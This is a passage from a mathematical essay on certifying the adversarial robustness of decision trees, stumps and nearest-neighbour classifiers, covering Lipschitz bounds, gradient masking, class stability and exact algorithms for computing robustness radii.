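The staircase rounds each feature up to a multiple of $1/c$. With $c = 255$, it only reduces the input to 8-bit precision, so the network works much as before and is just as easy to fool. But every sampled gradient is zero with probability 1, so CLEVER treats the network as constant and rates it as highly robust.

CLEVER is meant for Lipschitz functions, and $f$ isn't one. Goodfellow therefore replaces each vertical jump with a narrow ramp, which makes the staircase Lipschitz. If the ramps take up a millionth of each step, a thousand random samples of one feature all miss them with a probability of about 99.9 percent, although the slope on the ramps is a million. The function now satisfies the theory, but the estimate is still wrong because sampling gives no upper bound on a gradient.

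Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that anyone who evaluates their own network knows about the staircase and can allow for it. Since $h(x)$ is close to $x$, they can treat the staircase as the identity when computing gradients. Weng, Zhang and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with two input transformations that hide its gradient. With the second most likely class as the target, the average CLEVER score was 0.142 without transformation, 0.102 when they reduced the images from 8 bits to 3, and 0.115 with JPEG compression. Hiding the gradient no longer raised the score. This answers the staircase example, but the score is still an estimate and not a certificate.

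The remedy doesn't carry over to trees. A staircase with 255 steps resembles a straight line, so one can use the line's gradient, but a stump with one threshold doesn't resemble any particular smooth function. The gradient of a smooth substitute would depend on how steep one chose to make it. Weng and colleagues also derive a certificate from a bound on second derivatives, but a tree's second derivatives are zero inside each box, so that formula would give an infinite radius too.

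### Are trees immune to attack?

A related claim is that trees resist adversarial attacks because they have no useful gradient. The standard attacks on neural networks do depend on the gradient. The fast gradient sign method moves each feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss, and projected gradient descent repeats smaller such steps. On a tree alone, the gradient is zero, so neither method changes the input.

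In *Soft Learning*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) turn this into a theorem on "partial adversarial immunity". They average the predictions of up to 15 different classifiers, including trees, nearest-neighbour models and small neural networks. Under the theorem, the average still predicts the correct class if the piecewise-constant models agree on that class and carry more than half the weight, and if the perturbation is too small to move the input out of its cell in any of them. They restrict the theorem to white-box gradient attacks, in which the attacker knows the model and follows its gradient. They acknowledge that perturbations computed on another model, or found by querying this one, remain possible threats.

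This guarantee depends on the input staying in its cell, not on the zero gradient. Within the cell, a tree's output stays the same however the attacker found the perturbation. Once the input leaves the cell, the zero gradient offers no protection. An attacker may move the input across a tree's threshold by following the gradients of the networks in the average.

The proof also has a gap. Suppose trees have 60 percent of the weight and give the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.6, while a network has the remaining weight and gives that class a probability of 1. The average is $0.6\times0.6 + 0.4\times1 = 0.76$. An attack that lowers the network's probability to 0 reduces the average to 0.36, which changes the prediction even though the input stays in the same cell of every tree. The proof works if the trees put all their probability on one class, but the random forest that Aledhari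 and colleagues use often won't do so because it averages the class shares in its leaves. Their evidence for the theorem is a count of the models that qualify as immune, three out of eight, not the result of an attack.

Goodfellow uses the term gradient masking for any defence that works by making the gradient useless to an attacker. Weng and colleagues list several such defences that others bypassed by taking gradients at an earlier layer, replacing the non-differentiable part with a smooth one, or adding a little random noise before the attack. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) report in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that stronger attacks later broke most defences that came without a proof.

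An attacker hardly needs such tricks against trees. Someone who has the model can read the thresholds directly, and someone who can only submit applications can find them by bisection. If the lender approves an income of 90,000 euros and refuses 20,000, the threshold lies between them. Repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half in which the answer changes narrows the range from 70,000 euros to about 50 cents in 17 queries. The comparison by Chen and colleagues also included attacks that changed the predictions of boosted tree ensembles, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere.

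### Smooth scores that approach a step

If $L=0$ is wrong and $L$ is really infinite, dividing the margin by it gives a radius of zero at best. A family of smooth scores shows how this happens. For each $\tau > 0$, let

$$F_\tau(x) = \tanh\!\left(\frac{x-0.5}{2\tau}\right).$$

All these scores are negative below 0.5 and positive above it, so they make the same decisions, and an input at $x = 0.7$ always has a robustness radius of 0.2. The Lipschitz constant is the largest slope, $1/(2\tau)$, which occurs at 0.5, so the certified radius at 0.7 is $2\tau\tanh(0.1/\tau)$.

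| $\tau$ | Margin at 0.7 | $L$ | Certified radius | Slope at 0.7 | Margin divided by that slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.495 | 0.201 |
| 0.1 | 0.762 | 5 | 0.152 | 2.10 | 0.363 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 50 | 0.020 | 0.0000004 | 2.4 million |

From the first row to the last, the margin grows tenfold and $L$ grows a hundredfold, so the certified radius falls to a tenth. As $\tau$ shrinks further, the margin stays near 1 and the certified radius goes to zero like $2\tau$. The last column shows the zero-gradient fallacy. It uses the slope at the input in place of $L$, which gives a number that exceeds the true radius of 0.2 in every row and goes to infinity as $\tau$ goes to zero.

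These scores are the logistic smoothing that Kumar studies, rescaled from $[0, 1]$ to $[-1, 1]$. As $\tau$ goes to zero, they converge to the step at every point except 0.5. Any Lipschitz scores that converge to a step outside a null set have Lipschitz constants that grow without limit. If the constants had a common bound $L$, the step would also satisfy the Lipschitz inequality with constant $L$ outside that set, and we know that it doesn't.

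Straight ramps make the trade-off easier to see. Let the score rise linearly from $-1$ at $0.5-h$ to $1$ at $0.5+h$ and stay constant outside this interval. Its Lipschitz constant is $1/h$. If $h$ is at least 0.2, the input at 0.7 lies on the ramp, its score is $0.2/h$ and the certified radius is exactly 0.2, as it would be for a linear score. With a narrower ramp the score is 1 and the certified radius is only $h$. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026) uses ramps on a scale from 0 to 1, where the constant is $1/(2h)$, and its robustness bounds likewise get weaker as the ramps get narrower. (Smoothing by random noise can stabilise a classifier that is far from Lipschitz, as Yang and colleagues point out, but the guarantee then belongs to a new classifier.)

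### A local bound stops at the first jump

The local certificate can still work for a stump, because it requires a bound on the slope only within a ball of radius $R$ around the input. For example, if a stump's score is $1$ above 0.5 and $-1$ below, and the input is 0.7, then the score is constant within any ball of radius $R < 0.2$ and its local Lipschitz constant is zero. The margin divided by zero is infinite, so the cap applies and the certified radius is $R$. This approaches the exact radius as $R$ approaches 0.2. If the ball extends past 0.5, it contains the jump, and the local constant is infinite.

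If the values are instead 3 above 0.5 and 1 below, both are positive, so the class never changes and the robustness radius is infinite. The local certificate still stops at 0.2, because it measures the distance to the nearest jump in the score, whether or not that jump changes the class.

In a large ensemble, most jumps are small and few of them change the class. Suppose each of ten features has thresholds at 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95. Every value of a feature is then within 0.05 of a threshold. For inputs spread evenly and independently over the unit cube, the average $\ell_\infty$ distance to the nearest threshold on any feature is $0.05/11$, or about 0.0045. If all the thresholds produce jumps, the local certificate can't certify more than this on average, even if changing the class would require crossing dozens of them. Within the first cell, it certifies that the input stays in its box rather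 than bounding a slope, which is the same condition that Aledhari and colleagues use.

### Inputs on a grid

Computers store numbers with finite precision. A pixel's brightness in an ordinary image, for example, takes one of 256 levels, which become multiples of $1/255$ when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Goodfellow claims that on a digital computer every function is either constant or not Lipschitz, since rounding makes it change in jumps. But if only the stored numbers count as inputs, every function is Lipschitz, because there are finitely many pairs of distinct inputs and so the largest slope between two of them is finite. The topological proof doesn't apply here, because a grid isn't connected.

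On this grid, a stump with values $\pm1$ has its steepest slope between the two neighbours on either side of the threshold:

$$L = \frac{2}{1/255} = 510 .$$

The margin is 1, so the certified radius is $1/510$, or half a step. The nearest other input is a full step away, so the certificate covers only the input itself. An input next to the threshold gets the same radius as one a hundred steps away. For any two output values with opposite signs, the jump is larger than the margin on either side, so the certified radius is always less than one step.

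A score made of many small jumps gives a better certificate. Suppose a hundred stumps on one feature each raise the score by 0.02 at a different grid point. The steepest slope is $0.02 \times 255 = 5.1$, so an input with a margin of 0.4 gets a certified radius of 0.078, or 20 steps. This certificate is valid, but it depends on the grid. If the same feature has 16-bit precision and the thresholds stay where they are, the constant rises to about 1,311 and the certified radius falls to 0.0003. For the single stump with its threshold at 0.5, double-precision numbers give a constant of about $3.6\times10^{16}$. A constant that large is no more useful than an infinite one, even though Goodfellow's statement is mathematically wrong.

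## What the missing Lipschitz bound does and does not imply

A tree's score has no finite Lipschitz constant, so dividing the margin by $L$ certifies nothing. It is tempting to shorten this to "trees admit no certified robustness radius". That sentence could mean at least four things, and two of them are false:

| Possible meaning | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The tree's own score has no finite Lipschitz constant. | True |
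| No Lipschitz score makes the same decisions as the tree. | False |
| No single prediction of a tree has a positive robustness radius. | False, except on the decision boundary |
| No positive radius follows from the margin alone for all stumps. | True |

### Every classifier jumps somewhere

The proofs that a step function isn't Lipschitz show that a tree's score isn't Lipschitz either. At the level of labels, however, trees are no worse than other classifiers. Liu and Hansen (2025), in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, note that on a connected domain no classifier is Lipschitz unless it gives the same class almost everywhere. A neural network that answers "approve" or "refuse" is therefore as discontinuous as a stump. But unlike a tree, a standard network derives its labels from a continuous score, whose Lipschitz constant can be bounded with little computation.

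Even for a network, the Lipschitz constant $L$ alone does not indicate robustness. Liu and Hansen give an example on the interval from $-1$ to $1$ with the gap $(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$ removed. One function labels the left part 0 and the right part 1, and another labels them 0 and 1,000. Because of the gap, both functions are Lipschitz, with constants $1/(2\varepsilon)$ and $500/\varepsilon$. They describe the same classification task, but the second constant is a thousand times the first.

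Dividing a network's score by its Lipschitz constant $L$ gives a score with $L = 1$ and the same decisions. The margins change by the same factor, so the certified radius $|F(x)|/L$ stays the same. A network with a constant of at most 1 can still memorise noise. *Pay attention to your loss* trains one to 99.96 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. Ordinary training tends to push $L$ up. The same paper proves that if an unconstrained network's cross-entropy loss goes to zero on a training set with at least two classes, $L$ goes to infinity, because the loss approaches zero only if the scores at fixed training points grow without limit.

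The ratio $|F(x)|/L$ is therefore the meaningful quantity, although it too depends on the choice of score. The smooth scores $F_\tau$ that approach a step all make the same decisions, yet their certified radii at one input ranged from 0.199 down to 0.020. For any classifier, some score gives the best certificate.

### A Lipschitz score for any tree

For a classifier $f$ with classes $-1$ and $+1$, the signed distance is

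$$d_f(x) = \begin{cases} \ \ \,\operatorname{dist}\bigl(x, \{f=-1\}\bigr) & \text{if } f(x)=+1,\\ -\operatorname{dist}\bigl(x, \{f=+1\}\bigr) & \text{if } f(x)=-1. \end{cases}$$

Its absolute value is the robustness radius $r^*(x)$ by definition. What needs proof is that it is Lipschitz with constant 1.

Suppose first that $x$ and $y$ get the same class. For any $z$ of the other class, the triangle inequality gives $\|x-z\| \le \|x-y\| + \|y-z\|$. Taking the infimum over $z$ gives $r^*(x) \le \|x-y\| + r^*(y)$. Swapping $x$ and $y$ gives $r^*(y) \le \|x-y\| + r^*(x)$, so the two radii differ by at most $\|x-y\|$.

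Now suppose that $f(x)=+1$ and $f(y)=-1$. Walk along the straight segment from $x$ to $y$, and let $w$ be the point where class $-1$ first appears. There are points of both classes at $w$ or arbitrarily close to it, so $r^*(x) \le \|x-w\|$ and $r^*(y) \le \|w-y\|$. Since $w$ lies on the segment,

$$|d_f(x)-d_f(y)| = r^*(x)+r^*(y) \le \|x-w\|+\|w-y\| = \|x-y\|.$$

The argument works in any norm. Von Berg and colleagues state the result for $\ell_2$ and for path-connected domains, where a path joins any two points, but their proof also uses the straight segment between the points, so it needs a convex domain. In a horseshoe-shaped domain with one class at each tip, two facing points at distance 1 may each be the other's nearest point of the opposite class. The signed distance then goes from $1$ to $-1$ over a distance of 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 2. The constant is at most 2 on any domain,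 since $r^*(x)$ and $r^*(y)$ are each at most $\|x-y\|$ when the classes differ.

Recovering the classes from the sign of the signed distance requires a convention at zero. Von Berg and colleagues set $\operatorname{sign}(0)=+1$ and assume that the region of class $+1$ is closed, meaning that it contains its boundary. The lending tree violates this assumption. It approves applicants with an income of exactly 30,000 euros but refuses those with a debt share of exactly 0.4. The signed distance is zero in both cases, so no choice of $\operatorname{sign}(0)$ gives the correct class for both. The sign and the tree disagree only on the decision boundary, which is a null set.

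With income rescaled so that 30,000 euros becomes 0.15, an applicant at $(0.6, 0.2)$ has a signed distance of 0.2, because the debt threshold is closer than the income threshold. An applicant at $(0.05, 0.7)$ needs 0.10 more income and 0.30 less debt share, so her signed distance is $-0.30$ in $\ell_\infty$, $-0.316$ in $\ell_2$ and $-0.40$ in $\ell_1$. In each norm, the Lipschitz certificate with $L = 1$ gives the exact radius for both applicants. The signed distance is a Lipschitz score that produces the same decisions as the tree, even though the tree's own score is not Lipschitz.

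A Lipschitz constant of 1 also doesn't force a simple decision boundary. *Pay attention to your loss* trains a network with this constraint to reproduce the signed distance to a Koch snowflake refined four times, which has corners at several scales. For more than two classes, Liu and Hansen use a vector whose entry for the predicted class is the distance to the boundary and whose other entries are zero. They prove this vector is 1-Lipschitz in every $\ell_p$ norm from $\ell_1$ to $\ell_\infty$.

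### Completeness, and what it costs

Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, uses the same construction to prove a completeness theorem. For ReLU networks, no fast method can be both sound and complete in the usual sense unless P = NP. Leino therefore uses a weaker definition of completeness, which requires only that whenever a function class can produce a decision boundary, it contains at least one function with that boundary for which the method certifies exactly the robust inputs. He proves that certification with a global Lipschitz constant is complete in this sense over the class of all Lipschitz functions. The proof bounds the difference between any two components of the distance vector by 1, which avoids the factor $\sqrt2$ that a bound on the whole vector would introduce.

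The theorem is about which scores exist, and it helps a designer who can still choose the score. It is of little help to someone who already has a tree, because evaluating the signed distance at $x$ requires finding the distance to the nearest input of the other class, which is the radius they wanted from the certificate. The Lipschitz property doesn't make that distance any easier to compute.

The class of functions also matters. Networks with ReLU activations are piecewise linear, and Leino proves that Lipschitz certification in $\ell_2$ is not complete over such networks. His counterexample is the boundary $\max(x_1,x_2)=0$, which is also the boundary of a tree with two splits. Outside the corner, the points at distance $\varepsilon$ from the boundary form a circular arc. The level curves of a piecewise-linear score are made of straight pieces, so none can match the arc. Using an exact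 local Lipschitz constant instead of the global one doesn't fix this.

The lending tree has such a corner. The score $\min(x_1-0.15,\ 0.4-x_2)$ gives the same decisions as the tree away from the boundary and has $L=1$. At $(0.05, 0.7)$ it equals $-0.30$, so it certifies a radius of 0.30, while the true $\ell_2$ radius is 0.316. This gap is small, but it grows with the number of features that meet at the corner. If approval required $d$ such conditions and an applicant missed each by 0.1, the score would certify 0.1 while the true radius would be $0.1\sqrt d$, which is ten times as large for 100 features.

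Leino measures the loss by volume. In the cube of side $\varepsilon$ just outside a corner of $d$ perpendicular faces, a score of this kind certifies no interior point at radius $\varepsilon$. The share of the cube that really lies within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary is

$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}\cdot\frac{1}{2^d},$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. This is 79 percent for $d=2$ but only 0.25 percent for $d=10$, so in ten dimensions almost the whole cube is robust and uncertified.

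More neurons can round off the level curves. On an artificial two-dimensional dataset with one right-angled corner, two hidden neurons can produce a boundary that is robust at every data point. But when Leino trained networks with 2, 20 and 200 hidden neurons, only the largest came close to 100 percent verified accuracy. He warns against extrapolating from this example and suggests smooth activation functions as a remedy.

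His argument depends on Euclidean distance. In $\ell_\infty$, the distance from a point to a box is the largest amount by which any feature falls outside its interval, and in $\ell_1$ it is the sum of those amounts. Both distances are piecewise linear, so a tree's signed distance is too in these norms. The simple score above is already exact in $\ell_\infty$ at $(0.05, 0.7)$.

### One prediction, or all stumps at once

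An input in the interior of a leaf's box has a positive robustness radius, because it can move at least as far as the nearest face of the box without changing leaves. Only inputs on the decision boundary have radius zero, and under a continuous distribution such inputs have probability zero. But if the lender records incomes in whole thousands, many applicants may have incomes exactly at the threshold.

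For a fixed tree, almost every input has a positive radius, but the radii have no common positive lower bound. Any other classifier that uses both classes on a connected domain also lacks such a bound, because the regions of the two classes must touch somewhere.

The claim about margins concerns all stumps at once. Suppose someone proposes a rule that turns a margin of 1 into a certified radius $\rho>0$, whatever the stump. Take an input $x$ and the stump

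$$F(x') = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } x' \ge x-\eta,\\ -1 & \text{if } x' < x-\eta, \end{cases}$$

with $0<\eta<\rho$. The margin at $x$ is 1 and the robustness radius is $\eta$, so the rule certifies a distance within which the class changes. Letting $\eta$ go to zero refutes every positive $\rho$ without changing the margin. A sound rule that sees only the margin, or even the margin and both leaf values, can certify nothing but zero.

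A margin alone does not prove robustness for either a continuous score or a decision stump. For a continuous score, we also need a bound on the Lipschitz constant $L$, and for a stump, we need the position of the threshold.

### Average distance as a measure of stability

Someone who wants a single number for a whole classifier can average the radii. Liu and Hansen proposed this measure under the name class stability. They integrate the distance to the decision boundary over a region, while von Berg and colleagues take its expected value over the data:

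$$S(f)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[r^*(x)\bigr].$$

Unlike $L$, this number depends only on the decisions, not on the score behind them. It also separates classifiers that all have an infinite Lipschitz constant. On the interval from $-1$ to $1$, the integral is 1 for a step at 0 and 5/4 for a step at $-1/2$, which lies further from most of the interval. The integral is 0 for a function that gives rational and irrational numbers opposite labels. Liu and Hansen also flip the labels of two isolated points, $-0.5$ and $0.5$, in the step at 0. They report a stability of 0.5 for the result, but integrating the distance gives 0.375. Their second definition ignores label changes on null sets, so the two flipped points do not affect it. The two definitions agree for trees because every leaf's box has positive volume.

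Class stability needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a tree that refuses every applicant has infinite radii if inputs may be any real numbers: its prediction never changes. Since $S$ is an average, it can also be large even when some applicant is one euro from a refusal. For a score with a finite Lipschitz constant $L$, averaging the certified radii gives a lower bound, $S(f)\ge \mathbb{E}|F(x)|/L$, which von Berg and colleagues call normalized co-stability. The bound gives no information for a tree's own score, but $S$ is still well defined.

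### A law of robustness for discontinuous classifiers

Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that Lipschitz functions need many parameters to fit noisy data smoothly. Von Berg and colleagues replace the Lipschitz constant with class stability and obtain a similar law for classifiers that jump. Their main version, for two classes and $\ell_2$, makes these assumptions:

- The classifiers come from a finite set $\mathcal F$, and $p=\log|\mathcal F|$ is at least the number $n$ of training examples.
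- The inputs have $d$ features, lie in a bounded domain and satisfy isoperimetry with constant $c$. This means that every bounded function $g$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ stays close to its mean: $\mathbb P(|g-\mathbb E g|\ge t)\le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$.
- Even the best classifier in $\mathcal F$ has an error rate $R^*$ of at least $\varepsilon>0$ on new data, for example because some labels are wrong.
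- The sample is large enough for random fluctuations to be small compared with $\varepsilon$.

They also need the conditions that make the signed distance work. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in $\mathcal F$ whose training error is at most $R^*-\varepsilon$ satisfies

$$S(f) < \max\left\{\frac{3K}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{c\,p}{n\,d}},\ \sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\log\frac{6K}{\varepsilon}}\right\},$$

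where $K$ is a constant that the proof doesn't specify.

The proof combines two facts. The distance to the boundary is 1-Lipschitz, so by isoperimetry it is close to its average $S$ for most inputs. A classifier with a large $S$ therefore rarely comes near its own boundary, and away from the boundary it behaves like a Lipschitz function with a constant of about $2/S$. Such functions have little capacity to fit random labels. A training error below $R^*$, the best error possible on new data, requires fitting some of the noise, and a set of very stable classifiers can do that only if it is very large. (The uniform distribution on a sphere, one of the authors' examples of isoperimetry, isn't on a convex domain. Since the signed distance has a constant of at most 2 everywhere, the argument should survive with larger numbers in the bound.)

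Suppose the inputs have a typical length of about 1 and $c$ doesn't grow with $d$, as on the unit sphere. With $p\approx n$, the bound on $S$ is of order $1/\sqrt d$, so the average input is close to the boundary when $d$ is large. To keep $S$ fixed as $d$ grows, $p$ must be of order $nd$. If each parameter has a fixed range and precision, $p$ is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. For a tree, $p$ grows with the number of splits the class allows. With 20 features and 255 candidate thresholds on each, a split has 5,100 options and adds $\ln 5{,}100\approx 8.5$ to $p$, while the shape of the tree and the leaf labels add about 2 more per split. For 10,000 applicants, $p$ reaches $n$ at about 950 splits. The law as stated doesn't cover classes of much smaller trees.

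The law also does not cover a large tree that stops before its training error falls below $R^*$. For the trees it does cover, the usual scaling of features to $[0,1]$ weakens the bound. If the features are independent and uniform on that interval, the smallest valid $c$ grows in proportion to $d$, and the bound at $p\approx n$ no longer shrinks as features are added. If changing a single feature can always change a tree's predicted class, the tree's radii are at most 1 on this domain even without the law, so the law may rule out nothing more.

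Von Berg and colleagues tested their theory on neural networks, not trees. They trained networks of increasing width on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to at least 99 percent training accuracy, and found that stability rose with width and then levelled off. The pattern also held on MNIST for networks with step activations, whose scores are piecewise-constant. But they estimated each radius from the smallest successful attack, which can only overestimate it. Where every attack failed, they recorded a radius of 2. The attacks they name follow gradients, so the estimates for step activations may be especially unreliable. In a separate test on Gaussian data, widening the networks stopped improving stability once the data were spread out enough, and the widest networks became less stable.

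The law gives a necessary condition, but Von Berg and colleagues leave open whether a large $p$ is also sufficient under suitable training, so adding trees to an ensemble doesn't by itself make it stable. The law bounds an average from above, so it doesn't certify any individual prediction. The formula contains $p$, $n$, $d$, $c$ and $\varepsilon$ but no thresholds, so two trees from the same class get the same bound even if one has a threshold one euro below an applicant's income and the other has one 60,000 euros below it.

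## The exact radius of a single tree

We can compute the robustness radius of a single tree exactly from its thresholds. The prediction changes only if a perturbation moves the input into a leaf of another class. Each leaf's region is a box, so the radius is the distance from the input to the nearest box of another class. Chen and colleagues compute this distance in time proportional to the size of the tree.

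### From boxes to a radius

Chen and colleagues send an input to the left child when it lies exactly on a threshold, so every node's region has the form $B = (l_1, r_1] \times \dots \times (l_d, r_d]$. The algorithm has three steps.

1. Compute the boxes from the root down. At a node that compares feature $t$ with the threshold $\eta$, replace $r_t$ by $\min(r_t, \eta)$ for the left child and $l_t$ by $\max(l_t, \eta)$ for the right child.
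2. For each leaf whose class differs from that of $x$, compute the smallest change in each feature that brings $x$ into the leaf's box:

$$\epsilon_t(x,B) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } l_t < x_t \le r_t,\\ x_t - r_t & \text{if } x_t > r_t,\\ l_t - x_t & \text{if } x_t \le l_t. \end{cases}$$

3. Measure each of these vectors in the chosen norm and keep the smallest result:

$$r^*(x) = \min_{\text{leaves } i \text{ of another class}} \|\epsilon(x, B^i)\|.$$

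The result is exact because the intervals of a box don't depend on each other, so moving each feature by the smallest amount that brings it into its interval minimises all the norms at once. Chen and colleagues wrote the algorithm for $\ell_\infty$, and *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extended it to the other norms and to $\ell_0$.

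### A worked example

Take a tree with two features whose root asks whether $x_1 \le 0.5$. On the left, a second node gives class $-$ if $x_2 \le 0.4$ and $+$ otherwise. On the right, another node gives $+$ if $x_1 \le 0.95$ and $-$ otherwise. The input $(0.7, 0.6)$ gets class $+$, and there are two $-$ leaves to check:

| Leaf of class $-$ | Size of the changes | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_0$ |
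|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower left: $x_1 \le 0.5$, $x_2 \le 0.4$ | $(0.2,\ 0.2)$ | **0.2** | 0.283 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Far right: $x_1 > 0.95$ | $(0.25,\ 0)$ | 0.25 | **0.25** | **0.25** | **1** |

The radius is 0.2 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.25 in $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$, and the nearest leaf of the other class depends on the norm. Under $\ell_\infty$, moving both features by 0.2 is the same distance as moving one of them by 0.2. Under $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$, moving the second feature adds to the distance, so the far-right leaf is closer.

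The nearest face of the input's box is at $x_1 = 0.5$, a distance of 0.2 in all three norms. Crossing only this face leads to another $+$ leaf. A certificate that only guarantees that the input stays in its box would therefore give a radius of 0.2, which is less than the true radius in $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees*, use the same leaf-by-leaf search to find the smallest change that would reverse a decision, for instance to advise a refused loan applicant. They state that for trees like this one, the nearest point is the same whether the search minimises the $\ell_1$ distance, the squared $\ell_2$ distance or a combination of them. This is true within each leaf, but the choice of distance can change which leaf is nearest. From $(0.65, 0.6)$, reaching the lower-left leaf takes changes of $(0.15, 0.2)$ and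 reaching the far-right leaf takes $(0.30, 0)$. The lower-left leaf is nearer in $\ell_2$ (0.25 against 0.30), while the far-right leaf is nearer in $\ell_1$ (0.30 against 0.35).

### Visiting each node once

Storing a box for every node and measuring the distances takes $O(nd)$ time for a tree with $n$ nodes and $d$ features. A tree with 1,000 nodes on 784-pixel images requires storing roughly 784,000 intervals, although each child's box differs from its parent's in only one interval.

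Chen and colleagues avoid the repetition with a depth-first search that keeps a single box in memory. Going down to a child tightens one interval, and coming back up restores it. The search also tracks $p$, the largest change that any feature has needed so far. Tightening an interval can only increase the change that its feature needs, so the new $p$ is the maximum of the old $p$ and that change. At a leaf of another class, $p$ is the $\ell_\infty$ distance to the box. Each node takes constant time, so the whole search takes $O(n)$ time.

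In the example, $p$ starts at 0 and rises to 0.2 at the root's left child, because $x_1$ must fall from 0.7 to 0.5. The lower-left leaf also needs a change of 0.2 in $x_2$, so $p$ stays at 0.2, which becomes the best distance so far. On the right side, $p$ is 0 until the far-right leaf raises it to 0.25, which doesn't improve on 0.2. The best distance has to start at infinity, not at 0 as in the published pseudocode, because taking a minimum can never raise it. For $\ell_2$, the algorithm can instead keep the sum of the squared changes and replace one term at each step.

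This still takes more work than a Lipschitz certificate, which needs only one evaluation of the score. Evaluating a tree follows one path from the root, whereas finding the exact radius may require visiting every node. In practice the difference hardly matters. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada needed at most 140 milliseconds per input, on average, for ordinary CART trees on six datasets. They also tested Feature Tweaking, an earlier method that its inventors claimed was optimal for a single tree. On breast-cancer data it found changes with an average $\ell_2$ size of 0.36, while the exact minimum averaged 0.13. On handwritten digits the averages were 1.48 and 0.04. A heuristic can therefore badly overestimate the radius even for a single tree.

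### Open edges and impossible inputs

The boxes exclude their lower edges, so points in a box sometimes come arbitrarily close to the minimum distance in the formula without reaching it, as with the lender's one-euro radius. In the example, raising $x_1$ by exactly 0.25 gives 0.95, which still gets class $+$.

This matters only when $\varepsilon$ equals the radius. Wang, Zhang and colleagues treat a leaf as within reach if its distance is at most $\varepsilon$, so their test errs on the safe side. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$ in $\ell_2$, it does not certify the example, although no input within that distance gets class $-$. In $\ell_0$ an open edge can make a bigger difference. An input with $x_1 = 0.95$ has to change one feature to reach the far-right leaf, but the formula gives that feature a change of zero and so doesn't count it.

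The nearest point of a box may not be a possible input. If $x_1$ can't exceed 0.9, no input can reach the far-right leaf, and the $\ell_2$ radius at $(0.7, 0.6)$ rises from 0.25 to 0.283. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada handle such limits by adding them to each leaf's constraints. Their method can also hold a feature fixed or let it change in only one direction, such as an applicant's age, which can only increase.

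Categorical variables are often encoded with one feature per category, set to 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the rest. The box formula also allows values between 0 and 1, so it can underestimate the radius over real applicants. For ordinary trees, one can avoid this by trying every category of a variable within each leaf. Rounding the nearest point to a valid category isn't enough, because the rounded input may land in a different leaf.

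### The nearest cell of another class

The method also works when the cells aren't boxes. Any piecewise-constant classifier divides the input space into finitely many cells, and its robustness radius at an input is the distance from that input to the nearest cell of another class. The running time depends on the number of cells and how hard it is to compute the distance to each.

In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) apply this idea to classifiers with convex, flat-faced cells. They solve a small optimisation problem for each cell and find that the number of cells accounts for most of the running time. The table combines their cell counts with those for slanted trees and for networks whose units output only 0 or 1. The counts for nearest-neighbour classifiers use Euclidean distance.

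| Classifier | Number of cells | Distance to one cell |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with $L$ leaves | $L$ | one subtraction per feature |
| Tree with slanted splits | $L$ | a convex problem |
| Nearest neighbour, $n$ training points | $n$ | a convex problem with up to $n-1$ constraints |
| Vote of the $k$ nearest neighbours | up to $\binom{n}{k}$ | a convex problem with up to $k(n-k)$ constraints |
| Network with $m$ step units in its first layer | up to $2^m$ | a convex problem |

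When there are too many cells, Yang and colleagues search only those that contain nearby training points of another class. This gives an attack but not a certificate, because one of the skipped cells may be closer.

### Slanted splits

An oblique tree tests a weighted sum of features at each node, so its leaves are polytopes, regions with flat, slanted faces. The range allowed for one feature now depends on the values of the others, so the features can't be adjusted separately. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada instead solve one convex problem per leaf, a quadratic program for $\ell_2$ or a linear program for $\ell_1$. The $\ell_\infty$ distance also leads to a linear program.

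Suppose a leaf of another class requires $x_1 + x_2 \le 0.9$ and $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0.3$. The input $(0.7, 0.6)$ violates both conditions, and its $\ell_2$ distances to their boundary lines are 0.283 and 0.141. The nearest point that satisfies both conditions is $(0.6, 0.3)$, where the lines meet, at a distance of 0.316. The larger of the two distances to the lines is a lower bound on the distance to the leaf, but computing the exact distance requires considering both conditions together.

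These problems are small enough to solve exactly. Average times per input ranged from 2 to 810 milliseconds. The slowest were on census data with many categories, where the solver must also choose whole-number values. Oblique trees usually have far fewer leaves than ordinary ones, which partly offsets the harder problem at each leaf.

### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the class of its closest training point. The inputs that share a closest training point form that point's Voronoi cell. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that these cells are convex for Euclidean distance. Each face of a cell lies on a bisector, the set of points equally far from two training points.

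Constructing all the cells explicitly takes time exponential in the number of features. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, avoid this. For each training point $b$ of another class, they find the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that brings the input closer to $b$ than to every training point $a$ of its own class:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x+\delta-b\|_2^2 \le \|x+\delta-a\|_2^2 \ \text{ for all } a.$$

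The term $\|x+\delta\|_2^2$ cancels from both sides, leaving constraints that are linear in $\delta$. Each problem is a quadratic program, and the smallest solution over all $b$ is the exact radius. A commercial solver took 20 seconds to solve one program with 6,000 training points. Wang, Liu and colleagues solved the whole set in 3 seconds by discarding irrelevant constraints and programs in advance.

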